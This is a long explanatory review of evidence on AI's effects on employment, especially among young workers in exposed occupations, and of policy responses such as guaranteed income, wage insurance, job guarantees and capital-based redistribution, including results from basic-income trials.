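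Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems, like human workers, apply for vacancies, go through screening and can lose their jobs. When AI cost 70 per cent of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. Layoffs accounted for about three fifths of the lost human jobs and reduced hiring for the rest, though most of the people laid off found work again. When AI cost as much as people, firms laid off nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points, entirely because AI applicants filled vacancies that people would have taken. The rise was smaller with cheaper AI because firms could cut prices, sell more and hire more staff, whereas AI at the human wage gave them no saving to pass on.

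The elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly sales respond to a price cut, determined how many workers were displaced. Similarly, in the sausage example, the extra five sausages are made only if people want to eat them. Fofanah ran each version 30 times and reports narrow ranges around the results, but these ranges reflect chance differences between runs, not how closely the simulated market resembles a real one.

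According to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), job losses become visible before job creation does, so early figures would look worse than the eventual result. The paper's estimates are too imprecise to show whether new jobs make up for lost ones. On its scale, the main estimate is a loss of 9.4 in existing work and a gain of 5.9 in work that began later, with standard errors of 6.6 and 7.2, so neither number differs reliably from zero. Giving every industry the same weight turns the small net loss into a large net gain, which is also unreliable.

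### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on AI concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. Its main measure of an occupation's exposure to AI is based on how many of the occupation's tasks a language model could help people do much faster. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

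Firms did this by hiring fewer young people. Workers became less likely to leave their jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed. So the typical person affected is a graduate who never gets a first job as an analyst, and she is not counted in layoffs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks, especially for older workers.

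Pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, and no clear relation between exposure and starting pay among young new hires. Their data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. They suggest wages may be slow to adjust. If so, these occupations resemble the town with the $13 minimum, where the packers who could not get hired bore the loss and those who were hired kept their pay.

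Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, and when they adjust for remote work or for sensitivity to interest rates. Adjusting for how many graduates an occupation employs halves it, from 18 percentage points to 9 in their main regression. That could mean that something else has gone wrong for young graduates, or that AI is best at what universities teach. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some of the later fall was a return to normal, though by 2026 they were about 17 points below their pre-pandemic level. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points at ADP's clients but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey whose estimate was consistent with zero.

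Public data show a similar pattern. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares the change in young workers' employment in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. In administrative records from 21 states, young workers' employment in exposed jobs had fallen by about 16 per cent on this relative measure by the end of 2025. In the monthly household survey the relative fall was about 12 per cent, but it shrank to 2 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero when Meng and Chen gave every small group of workers equal weight.

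Meng and Chen then applied the same measure to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, and found relative falls of 15 to 18 per cent, which language models could not have caused. Employers may simply hire fewer beginners for jobs of this kind whenever they turn cautious. But older workers in exposed industries also lost employment in the earlier episodes, whereas this time their numbers seem to have held steady or grown, which counts against that explanation. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the recent decline to AI. They also cite a Danish study that found no particular fall in early-career employment at workplaces that had adopted it.

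*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, blame most of the weakness in youth employment on a cooling economy and a skills mismatch. It also cites figures from the job site Indeed that resemble the crowding in the warehouse example. In May 2026, about 30 per cent of applications for entry-level jobs came from people with at least ten years' experience. A slow job market could cause this even without AI.

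The effect on the workforce as a whole is hard to find. Total employment at the firms in the ADP sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the aggregate stability itself informative, and cite several other studies that agree. American employers did cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4 per cent, and that rate should be rising if automation were leaving many people without any job.

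### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts American employers announce, with the reasons they give. The latest edition, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), lists 75,321 announced cuts in November, 71 per cent more than in October. The total for the year to November was 692,510, down 41 per cent from the same months of 2025.

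AI's share of that smaller total has grown. Employers blamed it for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, about a fifth of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same figures. They blamed it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

The number of announced job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. In May 2026 it was 38,579, the highest monthly figure on record and 40 per cent of that month's total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). It fell to about 1,300 by October and rose to 20,992 in November. These swings look like the result of a few large companies announcing reorganisations, not of software steadily replacing workers.

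The figures are also weak because they record planned cuts, some spread over years, and rely on the reason the employer gives. A company that over-hired may prefer to tell its investors that it is adopting AI. Trade journalists have become sceptical too, as in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Even if the figures are accurate, this year's cuts amount to fewer than one in a thousand of America's roughly 160 million payroll jobs. But the count leaves out vacancies that companies decide not to fill, and the payroll data suggest that companies have adjusted mostly in this way.

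People who lose a long-held job usually find another, but it pays less. The classic study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), followed Pennsylvanians with at least six years' service after they left firms that were shrinking fast. Five years later they still earned about 25 per cent less than they otherwise would have. Someone who would have earned $40,000 a year would earn $30,000, a serious loss that could mean losing her house. But $30,000 is still two and a half times a $12,000 basic income, so claim 2 would not be true of her. It would be true of people who found only a few hours' work or none, and the 25 per cent average includes some of them. The Pennsylvanians were also looking for work in an economy where other employers still needed their skills.

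### Whether low-wage jobs go first

Claim 1 is about low-wage jobs, which forecasters ten years ago expected automation to affect most. The White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) estimated that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 per cent of those paying between $20 and $40 and 4 per cent of those paying more than $40. The forecast covered robots as well as software, and it matched recent experience, in which automation had mainly hurt workers with little education.

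Language models reversed the order. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that occupations exposed to language models pay more on average, and in the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates never make up more than about a third of the workforce. Financial analysts, for example, are more exposed than roofers or dishwashers. But some highly exposed workers earn modest wages, including bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs affected workers up to the age of 30, not only the youngest, so experience seems to protect clerks less than it protects lawyers. If claim 2 comes true for anyone in the near future, it is more likely to be office workers without degrees than junior analysts, because the office workers' pay is already closer to the level of a guarantee.

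Robots threaten a different group, the people who pack, lift and assemble. The layoffs announced in 2026 contain only hints of this. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, partly through automation. Announced cuts in transportation nearly tripled, to 45,685. But those in warehousing fell by 77 per cent, to 21,355, and those in retail fell by as much. Technology companies, whose staff are mostly well paid, announced 178,450 cuts. Industry totals do not show which jobs were cut, since a logistics company can dismiss its schedulers and keep its drivers. A wider range of employers now give AI as a reason for layoffs. By November they included insurers and makers of consumer goods, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

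Low pay also gives workers some protection from automation, because employers buy machines to save on wages. A robot that costs $9 an hour will replace a packer who earns $16 but not one who earns $8, while software that can do a $60-an-hour job is worth buying at several times the robot's price. Anything that raises low wages therefore leads employers to automate sooner.

The protection does not cover competition from other people. An accountant who loses her job to software cannot become a surgeon, but she can apply to run the front desk of a hotel, and she will probably be a strong candidate. If enough people do the same, the pay of receptionists, carers and shop assistants falls, or the least qualified among them stop getting hired, although no machine can do their work. Automation could therefore produce the low-wage workers of claim 2 by removing high-wage jobs.

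## Whether a guaranteed income would then be necessary

Claim 3 is that if automation leaves many people with no job that pays better than a basic income, they will need a guaranteed income. Whether that is right depends on what the income is for. It might keep people from destitution, give them a share of what the machines produce, or keep up the consumer spending that businesses depend on. A country could need a guaranteed income for one of these purposes and have better tools for the others.

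### Preventing destitution

Without public support, people whose work had lost its value would have to live on what they owned. Korinek and Juelfs note that the median American family's net worth covers only about two years of income, and that 47 per cent of families own no shares, even through a fund. If labour became economically redundant, so that wages fell below the cost of subsistence, most families would run out of money within a few years. They would then need income from a source other than wages. That part of claim 3 is hard to dispute, but a guaranteed income is only one such source.

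Take a woman who used to earn $3,000 a month and now works 160 hours a month for whatever her work is worth. At $8 an hour she earns $1,280. If machines push the rate down to 50 cents, she earns $80. With invented amounts for each kind of support, her monthly income would be:

| Support | Income at $8 an hour | Income at 50 cents an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,280 | $80 |
| Top-up guarantee of $1,000 | $1,280 | $1,000 |
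| Wage subsidy of 40% of earnings | $1,792 | $112 |
| Wage insurance: half of lost pay, up to $500 a month for two years | $1,780 | $580, then $80 |
| Guaranteed public job at $10 an hour | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Dividend of $100 from a public fund | $1,380 | $180 |
| UBI of $1,000 | $2,280 | $1,080 |

At $8 an hour, her income stays above $1,000 in every row. At 50 cents, it stays above $1,000 permanently only with either of the two guaranteed incomes or the public job. A minimum wage would make the 50-cent job illegal, and she would then get nothing from the subsidy or the insurance, because both require a job.

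The government pays no top-up while she earns $8 an hour, which is the argument for targeting. Suppose ten of every hundred adults have no income and the rest have more than $1,000 a month. Topping up the ten to $1,000 costs $10,000 a month. Paying all hundred $1,000 costs $100,000, most of which the government has to take back in tax from people who did not need it. If ninety of the hundred have no income, topping them up costs $90,000, so targeting saves little, and officials still have to check everyone's income.

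Korinek and Juelfs think targeted benefits do better than a UBI while wages still matter, but that a UBI becomes more attractive as labour becomes redundant. Officials would also find it harder to check people's income from capital than their wages, and a payment that everyone gets carries no stigma.

The changes needed at first would depend on the country. Austria already tops up the incomes of poor adults, so it could handle a moderate rise in unemployment by spending more on the same benefit, if it stopped requiring recipients to look for work when there are no jobs. In the United States, a healthy, childless adult who has used up her unemployment insurance has no federal cash benefit to fall back on.

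### Subsidies and insurance for people with jobs

The best-known wage subsidy is the American Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes only to people with earnings. It draws more people into work, and when more people compete for jobs, employers can pay less. Suppose the shops in a town employ 100 assistants at $12 an hour. They would hire ten more for each dollar that the wage fell, and ten more people would apply for each dollar that take-home pay rose. A subsidy of $3 an hour then brings the wage down to $10.50. The shops want 115 assistants at that wage, and 115 people want the jobs, because they take home $13.50. The workers and the shops each get half of the subsidy. Anyone in the same job who does not qualify for the subsidy earns $1.50 an hour less than before.

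Jesse Rothstein simulated the same process for the actual tax credit. According to Equitable Growth, he found that each dollar the government spent raised after-tax incomes by 73 cents, because employers captured part of the money by paying lower wages. For a negative income tax the figure was $1.39, since people who can afford to work less are harder to hire. Both figures depend on his assumptions about how strongly workers and employers respond to pay, and a minimum wage would limit how far pay could fall. They are still a reason to prefer support that people can keep without a job.

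Kasy and Lehner, in *Welfare for the 21st century*, reach a similar conclusion by considering workers' bargaining power. A worker who would lose her benefit along with her job is in a weaker position to ask for better pay or resist abuse, because she has more to lose if she is dismissed. An unconditional payment strengthens her position, even if she never quits, because she can afford to leave.

A 40 per cent wage subsidy also stops working as wages approach zero, because it adds almost nothing to them. The government could instead pay a fixed $6 for each hour of work, but the woman in the table would then have to spend 160 hours a month producing $80 of output to collect $960 of public money.

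Wage insurance suits people who have lost a good job and found a worse one, like many of the Pennsylvanians whose firms shrank. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) recommends it for the United States even at today's level of unemployment. The evidence it cites is mixed. An American study suggests that wage insurance got people back to work and paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but Canadian and German evaluations were less encouraging. Wage insurance also doesn't help graduates who never get a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

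Unemployment insurance has the same gap. Anthropic proposes extending it automatically in a severe downturn, with unemployment at about 10 per cent. People who have used it up, and new entrants to the workforce who can show that they have searched for work without success, would receive monthly payments for food, housing and healthcare. Apart from the proof of a search, these payments come close to a guaranteed income for people without jobs, and they would be available long before labour became redundant.

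### Whether support should require work

Some proposals for a world with little paid work would still ask people to do something for their money, such as public works or volunteering. Korinek and Juelfs think such conditions make sense only if people left to themselves would work too little. That could happen because an extra hour of someone's work benefits others, for example through company or political stability, or because people underestimate what work does for them. Their formula for the right subsidy adds the two effects. If an hour of someone's work is worth $2 to the people around him, and gives him $3 worth of structure and company when he expects only $1 worth, the subsidy should be $2 + ($3 − $1) = $4 an hour. If his commute adds to congestion, or if he wrongly believes that long hours make him happy, the right policy can be a tax.

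Korinek and Juelfs doubt that any government could get these numbers right, since people disagree about which social benefits work provides. There may also be cheaper ways to provide company and structure. Job loss badly damages health and family life, but retirement on average makes people happier, and they infer that the effect of not working depends heavily on how society regards it. They hope people could come to see the end of work as a retirement that humanity has earned.

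*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives some support to this. Unemployed people who reach retirement age can become happier even if their income and daily routine stay the same. But retirees do well mainly when they chose to stop working, and most lottery winners keep working. A 25-year-old whom no employer will hire has neither chosen to stop nor finished a career. Chan and colleagues conclude that cash alone is valuable but highly insufficient for wellbeing, though wellbeing is a higher standard than avoiding destitution.

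A job guarantee might meet that standard better. Kasy and Lehner evaluated one in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, which offered residents a job after nine months of unemployment. Nearly everyone who got an offer accepted. Over the life of the programme, employment rose by about 555 days per eligible worker, including some work in unsubsidised jobs, and participants had more social contact and structure in their days. People who had been unemployed for less time also left unemployment faster than those in comparable towns, so the promise of a job did not seem to stop them searching.

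Participants gained €153 a month in income, at a net public cost of about €220. A cash payment could have given them the same gain for about €67 less, so the programme was worth the money only if participants valued the work itself. The high take-up suggests that they did. Kasy and Lehner therefore regard a basic income and a job guarantee as complements, with cash as a floor for everyone and jobs for the long-term unemployed.

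It is harder to predict what would happen if half a country wanted a guaranteed job. The nearest precedent is in the Gulf states, most of which employed more than 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector in 2001. Chan and colleagues report that such jobs can sustain high wellbeing, but they also raise the pay people demand from private employers and create a risky dependence on the state. If machines did all the useful work more cheaply, a job guarantee would also amount to paying people for their time. That could be a good use of money for people who want such a job, but if people had to take one in order to eat, it would use up the leisure that automation had made possible.

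### Sharing the gains

A country could feed everyone and still leave nearly all of its new wealth with the owners of machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American figures for the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If wages shrink and income from capital grows, the distribution of income will come to resemble the distribution of wealth.

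A basic income alone would reduce inequality less than one might expect. Growiec and colleagues call a UBI neutral for inequality until one specifies who pays for it, because an equal payment leaves the gap in dollars unchanged. If one person has $20,000 and another $200,000, a $12,000 payment to each leaves them $180,000 apart. The payment does shrink the ratio between them from 10 to about 6.6, so "neutral" is too strong. But a flat payment that covers only subsistence would fall further and further behind a fast-growing economy.

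The main alternative is universal basic capital, under which everyone owns a stake in companies or in a fund that holds them. Its payments rise with profits, without a new vote in parliament. Growiec and colleagues think people would have to be barred from selling these stakes, because otherwise the poor would soon sell theirs and ownership would become concentrated again. Universal basic capital also changes political incentives, because under a tax-funded UBI a small group still owns the machines and has reason to move its money abroad or lobby for a smaller payment.

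Giving people capital is a poor way to help someone who loses her job next year. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost roughly $3 trillion, and a fund that paid out 4 per cent annually would need about $75 trillion to cover it. Anthropic proposes expanding the capital accounts that the federal government has begun to open for newborn children, giving priority to young adults and workers in exposed occupations. It would start now because the accounts take years to grow, but it concedes that they could not compensate for permanent job losses that happen soon.

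AI company leaders disagree about whether cash or ownership should come first. In remarks from the spring of 2026 that Weeks quotes, Altman said a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need" and proposed collective ownership of computing power or shares instead. OpenAI had already published a policy paper in April that, according to The Next Web (2026), proposes taxes on automated labour, trials of a 32-hour week, and a national wealth fund, with AI companies providing part of the fund's initial money.

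Musk goes much further. He expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years, with no poverty and a "universal high income", as Knight reports. Machines could make goods very cheap, but someone with no income still could not buy them, and land would stay scarce. Musk's forecast comes true only if some institution passes the output on to people who own nothing, and the remarks that Knight quotes do not describe one.

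In an essay of June 2026, which Knight quotes, Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour by a large amount, it will probably be necessary to provide "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". He suggests funding this with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Until then he would rely on better data and on incentives for firms to keep their staff. In the same essay, he writes that governments' early steps on AI are at least a year behind the technology. His company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise reserves basic income for unprecedented unemployment, as one option beside public wealth funds and shared equity. American unemployment is 4 per cent, so that condition is far from being met.

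In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had raised another possibility, that very rich companies might one day be able to keep paying human employees. Competition makes this doubtful, because a company with thousands of unneeded staff would have higher costs than a rival without them. Anthropic itself warns in its framework that any firm that slows down alone gives up the market to the others.

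Weeks, who writes a newsletter, objects more to the source of these plans than to their generosity. She argues that compute credits and other private schemes would make people dependent on corporations, whereas real redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes. Citizens can vote out a government that cuts their income, but not a company. The objection applies less to a wealth fund set up by law, which is closer to what OpenAI's paper describes. Voluntary giving does appeal to politicians, though. President Trump said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back", and that this would make the public very rich, according to Fortune (2026).

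### Keeping up consumer demand

Another argument for a guaranteed income is that businesses need customers, and workers replaced by machines may be unable to buy their products. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which firms foresee this danger and still automate too much.

Imagine an industry of many identical firms, each paying 100 workers $100 a day. An AI system can do any of the jobs for $30 a day, so replacing a worker saves s = w − c = $70, where w is the wage and c the cost of the AI, before counting the cost of fitting the AI into the business. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, so that extra cost rises with each worker replaced. Suppose it is $1 a day for the first worker, $2 for the second and so on.

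Workers are also customers. They spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their old pay from new work or benefits. Each replacement therefore reduces the industry's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.30, the lost sales ℓ are 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 a day. These losses are spread over all N firms, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only ℓ/N, or 3.5 cents a day if there are 1,000 firms.

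A firm acting alone keeps replacing workers until the next one costs as much to integrate as it saves, which is after about 70. If all the firms could decide together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales. They would stop when integration cost $70 − $35 = $35, after 35 workers. As shares of the workforce, the two amounts are

- acting alone: (s − ℓ/N)/k
- jointly best: (s − ℓ)/k

where k measures how quickly integration gets harder, and is $100 here. For a very large number of firms, the industry automates exactly twice as much as would be best for the firms themselves. For each firm, the daily effects are:

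| | Every firm replaces 35 | Every firm replaces 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by using AI | $2,450 | $4,900 |
| Lost sales | $1,225 | $2,450 |
| Integration cost | about $613 | $2,450 |
| Change in profit | about +$613 | $0 |
| Income of its original workers (was $10,000) | $7,550 | $5,100 |

When each firm replaces 70 workers, lost sales and integration costs cancel out the savings, so the owners gain nothing and the workers are much poorer. Yet a firm that stopped at 35 while the others went on to 70 would lose about $613 a day, because it would lose the same $2,450 in sales, save only $2,450 and pay $613 for integration. Talking to one another does not help the firms, because each one's best choice is to replace 70 workers whatever the others do.

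Suppose a UBI adds $1,000 a day to each firm's sales. A firm that replaces 70 workers is $1,000 better off than before anyone automated, and one that stops at 35 is about $387 better off. The difference is still $613, so every firm still replaces 70. People receive the UBI whether or not they have jobs, so it does not change how much spending disappears when a worker loses her pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a UBI could make the problem slightly worse, because higher sales may attract new firms, and each firm then bears a smaller share of the damage it does.

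Payments to displaced workers only, such as wage insurance, reduce the damage. If they raised the recovered share η from 30 to 60 per cent, ℓ would fall to $20 and the jointly best number would rise to 50. Firms would still replace 70, so the gap would be smaller only because the layoffs did less harm. Sharing profits with workers has little effect. With seven firms in the industry, each would replace 65 workers, and giving workers half of all profits would bring this down to about 64. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it imposes on other firms, about $35 a day here, which would bring firms back to 35 replacements. They stress that a UBI would still protect living standards.

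The model shows that a UBI is the wrong tool for slowing layoffs. It does not show that an economy needs a UBI to keep running, an idea Korinek and Juelfs consider a fallacy. An economy's output needs buyers, but they need not be people. Machines could make goods used only to build and run more machines. For example, data centers could replace farms. Where the buyers are people, they can spend income from shares, land or public benefits instead of wages.

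Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas partly anticipate this reply. In one extension of their model, owners spend some of their profits on the industry's products. This narrows the gap but does not close it, since each firm still bears only part of the loss it causes. But the model has only one industry, so it leaves out money that owners spend elsewhere. If they spend their savings on data centres, the construction industry gains the sales that shops have lost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling a single industry understates the problem because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. That is true of lost wages, but profits are also spent across industries, so the model could either understate or overstate the problem. They also say that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be the evidence to look for, and that displacement on the necessary scale has not happened.

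In the short run, demand can still collapse if many people lose their pay before investment rises enough to replace their spending. Unemployment insurance is a more direct remedy for that than a guaranteed income. Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic which found that extended benefits helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work. Knight quotes the commentator Robert Reich, who hopes that AI leaders will support redistribution in the longer run, once they realise how much they need a public that can afford their products. If Korinek and Juelfs are right, that may not happen, because owners could do good business with one another while everyone else went without. The case for paying everyone else would then have to rest on their needs or on fairness.

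### Paying for it as wages shrink

In 2016, 77 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a basic income. The ballot text set no amount, but the campaign suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child. The government estimated that this would cost about 208 billion francs a year, roughly 30 per cent of GDP. About 55 billion would come from benefits that the basic income replaced. Another 128 billion would come out of earnings, since everyone with a job would give up 2,500 francs of monthly pay, or all of it if they earned less. The remaining 25 billion would have to come from spending cuts or higher taxes, such as a doubling of value added tax from 8 to 16 per cent.

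A woman who earned 6,000 francs would have received 2,500 and given up 2,500, leaving her income unchanged. One who earned 2,000 would have ended up with 2,500, the same as someone with no job. Despite its name, the scheme would have worked as a guaranteed minimum, topping up lower incomes to 2,500 francs.

If wages disappeared, so would the 128 billion francs, and the other 80 billion would pay each adult about 960 francs a month. Even that is optimistic, because contributions from wages help to fund the benefits that the scheme was to replace, and people with less to spend would pay less value added tax. The rest of the budget would also lose revenue, since individual income taxes and social security contributions made up about half of all tax revenue across the OECD in 2023. A basic income funded in the Swiss way would therefore work while most people had jobs but fail in the situation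 that claim 3 describes.

Machines would still be producing goods, so the difficulty is in taxing the machines' owners. Korinek and Juelfs suggest a small UBI now, tied to the part of national income that does not come from labour. Suppose national income is 100, of which labour earns 60, and the UBI is a tenth of the other 40, or 4. If output doubles and labour's share falls to a fifth, the UBI is a tenth of the other 160, or 16, which is four times as much. The UBI grows when people need it and stays small if the forecasts of automation turn out to be wrong.

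Korinek and Juelfs favour taxes on pollution, and on land because landowners cannot reduce the amount of land to avoid a tax. Growiec and colleagues warn that natural resources now earn less than 5 per cent of income. They expect the best long-term source of tax revenue to be physical capital, mainly computers and robots. They reason that software is easy to copy, so once AI can do every job better than people, the hardware it runs on will be scarce and will earn nearly all income. A tax on the use of AI models would raise money for a while, but its revenue would fall as software's share of income shrank. The same could happen to Amodei's tax on "relevant companies" if it fell mainly on software.

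Once nearly all income comes from capital, inequality is proportional to (1 − τ)² if the state levies a capital tax at rate τ and pays out the proceeds equally. Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of incomes, which depends on the square of the gaps between people. Suppose one person receives $200,000 from robots and another nothing. A 50 per cent tax, shared equally, leaves them with $150,000 and $50,000. This halves the gap and cuts the variance to a quarter. A 100 per cent tax would make their incomes equal, but few people would build a robot if the state took everything it earned. Growiec and colleagues' calculation does not include this effect, because they deliberately leave out how people decide to save and invest. They also cite work that favours taxes on consumption during the transition, because a constant consumption tax does not discourage investment. Such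 a tax would fail later if machines used most of the output themselves.

Capital can also move to another country, so most of these proposals call for international agreement. Even if no capital moved, countries that own few of the machines would have little to tax, and many of them are poor, with wages already close to subsistence. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that giving every person in the world $100 a year would cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. No existing institution could collect that money.

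## How much people cut their work when given an unconditional income

The cost of a guaranteed income depends partly on how many recipients keep working and paying tax. Claim 4 is that some will work less, but losing one hour a week would matter far less than losing ten. Researchers have measured the change in trials that assign payments at random, and have studied events such as lottery wins, which give some people money for reasons unrelated to their jobs.

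### The OpenResearch trial

The most thorough trial in a rich country is one that Altman helped to fund after his 2016 offer. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports on 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in parts of Texas and Illinois, including Dallas and Chicago. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in the year before they enrolled. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, picked at random, received $1,000 a month whatever they earned, so the trial measured an income effect without a substitution effect. The other 2,000, the comparison group, received $50 a month, which probably helped to keep them in the study. The final survey was answered by 96 per cent of all participants.

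Vivalt and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the payments reduced employment by 3.9 percentage points. About 63 per cent of the control group had a job, so roughly 59 per cent of the recipients did. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to 7 points. The estimate combines survey answers, which show a fall of 2.2 points, with records that employers file with the states, which show a fall of 6.6. Employers' records leave out gig work and most self-employment, so a recipient who moved from a payroll job to driving for a ride-hailing company would seem to have stopped working. But the surveys showed no such shift. Recipients may have overstated their work in the surveys, since the payments seem to have made them think worse of people who do not work.

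Recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the controls, who averaged 30 hours. Time diaries on a phone app gave the same figure. Nearly all of the difference came from people without jobs. The share of recipients with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. If each missing worker would have worked 2,000 hours a year, the loss averages 78 hours per recipient, or 1.5 a week. Most recipients seem to have kept working as before, unlike the cleaner in the earlier example, who dropped a Saturday shift, while about one in 25 had no job but would otherwise have had one. Many low-paid jobs may not let people choose their hours. When the trial began, 44 per cent of participants with jobs would have preferred to work more or fewer hours than they did.

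The fall in hours, about a twentieth, is also much smaller than in the worked example based on Korinek and Juelfs' model, where a woman who received $1,000 a month and could choose her hours cut them by about a fifth. The example used invented figures, and its payments did not stop after three years.

Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower than the controls'. Recipients got $950 a month more than controls, or $11,400 a year, so they lost about 16 cents of other income for every extra dollar. Households lost more, because partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. When Vivalt and colleagues asked for household income as a single figure, the answers implied a fall of $4,200. The same kind of question seemed to exaggerate the fall in individual income, giving $2,300 where more detailed data gave $1,800, so they scaled the household figure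 down in proportion, to about $3,300. That is 29 cents per dollar, compared with 37 cents without the scaling. By the scaled estimate, a household that received $11,400 more was about $8,100 better off.

The gap in work between recipients and controls widened for most of the trial, then seemed to narrow as the payments neared their end. By then recipients were more likely than controls to be looking for work. After the payments stopped, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Work increased in both groups over the period. Landry (2024) notes in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* that full-time employment rose by more than 14 points and household income by almost $15,000. Recipients therefore worked more than they had before the payments, but less than they would have without them.

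Altman had wondered whether people would play video games or create new things. Recipients spent the largest share of their freed time on leisure, and they also spent more time on travel other than commuting. They became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so hardly changed. People in their twenties may have studied more, although that result is not statistically significant. The money did not help people find better work either. Recipients' average hourly pay was 11 cents lower than the control group's, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an increase of more than 60 cents.

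They also asked academic economists to forecast the results. On average, the economists slightly underestimated the falls in employment and hours, and they wrongly expected hourly pay to rise.

### A German trial with nearly the same fall in hours

In Germany, a charity paid €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021 to 107 people, also picked at random. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, compare them with 1,580 controls. Everyone in both groups lived alone, was 21 to 40 years old and had a monthly income of €1,100 to €2,600, so the payment raised recipients' income by at least 46 per cent. Relative to the controls, employment fell by 0.3 percentage points, with full-time employment down about 5 points and part-time employment up 3. Recipients also worked about 1.3 hours a week less. None of these changes is statistically significant at the usual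 5 per cent level.

The estimated falls in working hours are almost identical in the two trials, at 1.35 a week in Germany and 1.37 in the United States, so they do not show that Americans cut their hours more than Germans. Only the American fall is statistically significant, because the American trial paid about nine times as many people, which reduced the standard error from 1.0 hours to 0.6. For employment, the German margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 5. The German trial therefore rules out a collapse in employment, but not a fall as large as the American one of 3.9 points.

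The German participants were also unusual. More than two million people answered the public call for applicants, and about half of the final sample already supported a universal basic income. Some may have wanted to show that it works. This is a bigger concern for hours, which participants reported themselves, than for employment, which the researchers measured with social security records. The American recruits had answered letters that promised "$50 or more" a month, so fewer of them would have signed up with plans for a large sum.

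Researchers in both trials also asked people about their reservation wages, which should rise with a guarantee if the model is right. These wages hardly changed. The German recipients would have accepted a new job for €2,424 a month after tax on average, and the controls for €2,497, a difference well within the margin of error. Both groups would have accepted a pay cut of about 11 per cent before quitting. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant change either. People may answer such questions by thinking of what similar jobs pay, which the trials did not alter. Still, the answers don't support the idea that people with a guarantee will hold out for better pay.

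### Payments that depend on earnings

Finland's trial was nearly the reverse of the American one. In 2017 and 2018, 2,000 randomly selected people on benefits received a basic income equal to the minimum unemployment benefit it replaced. Those who stayed unemployed were no richer than before, but they could now keep the payment if they found a job, and the state no longer required them to look for one. Before the change, a person who took a job paying €2,000 a month lost 66 per cent of the pay to tax and reduced benefits, and so gained €680. A person in the experiment lost 43 per cent and gained €1,140.

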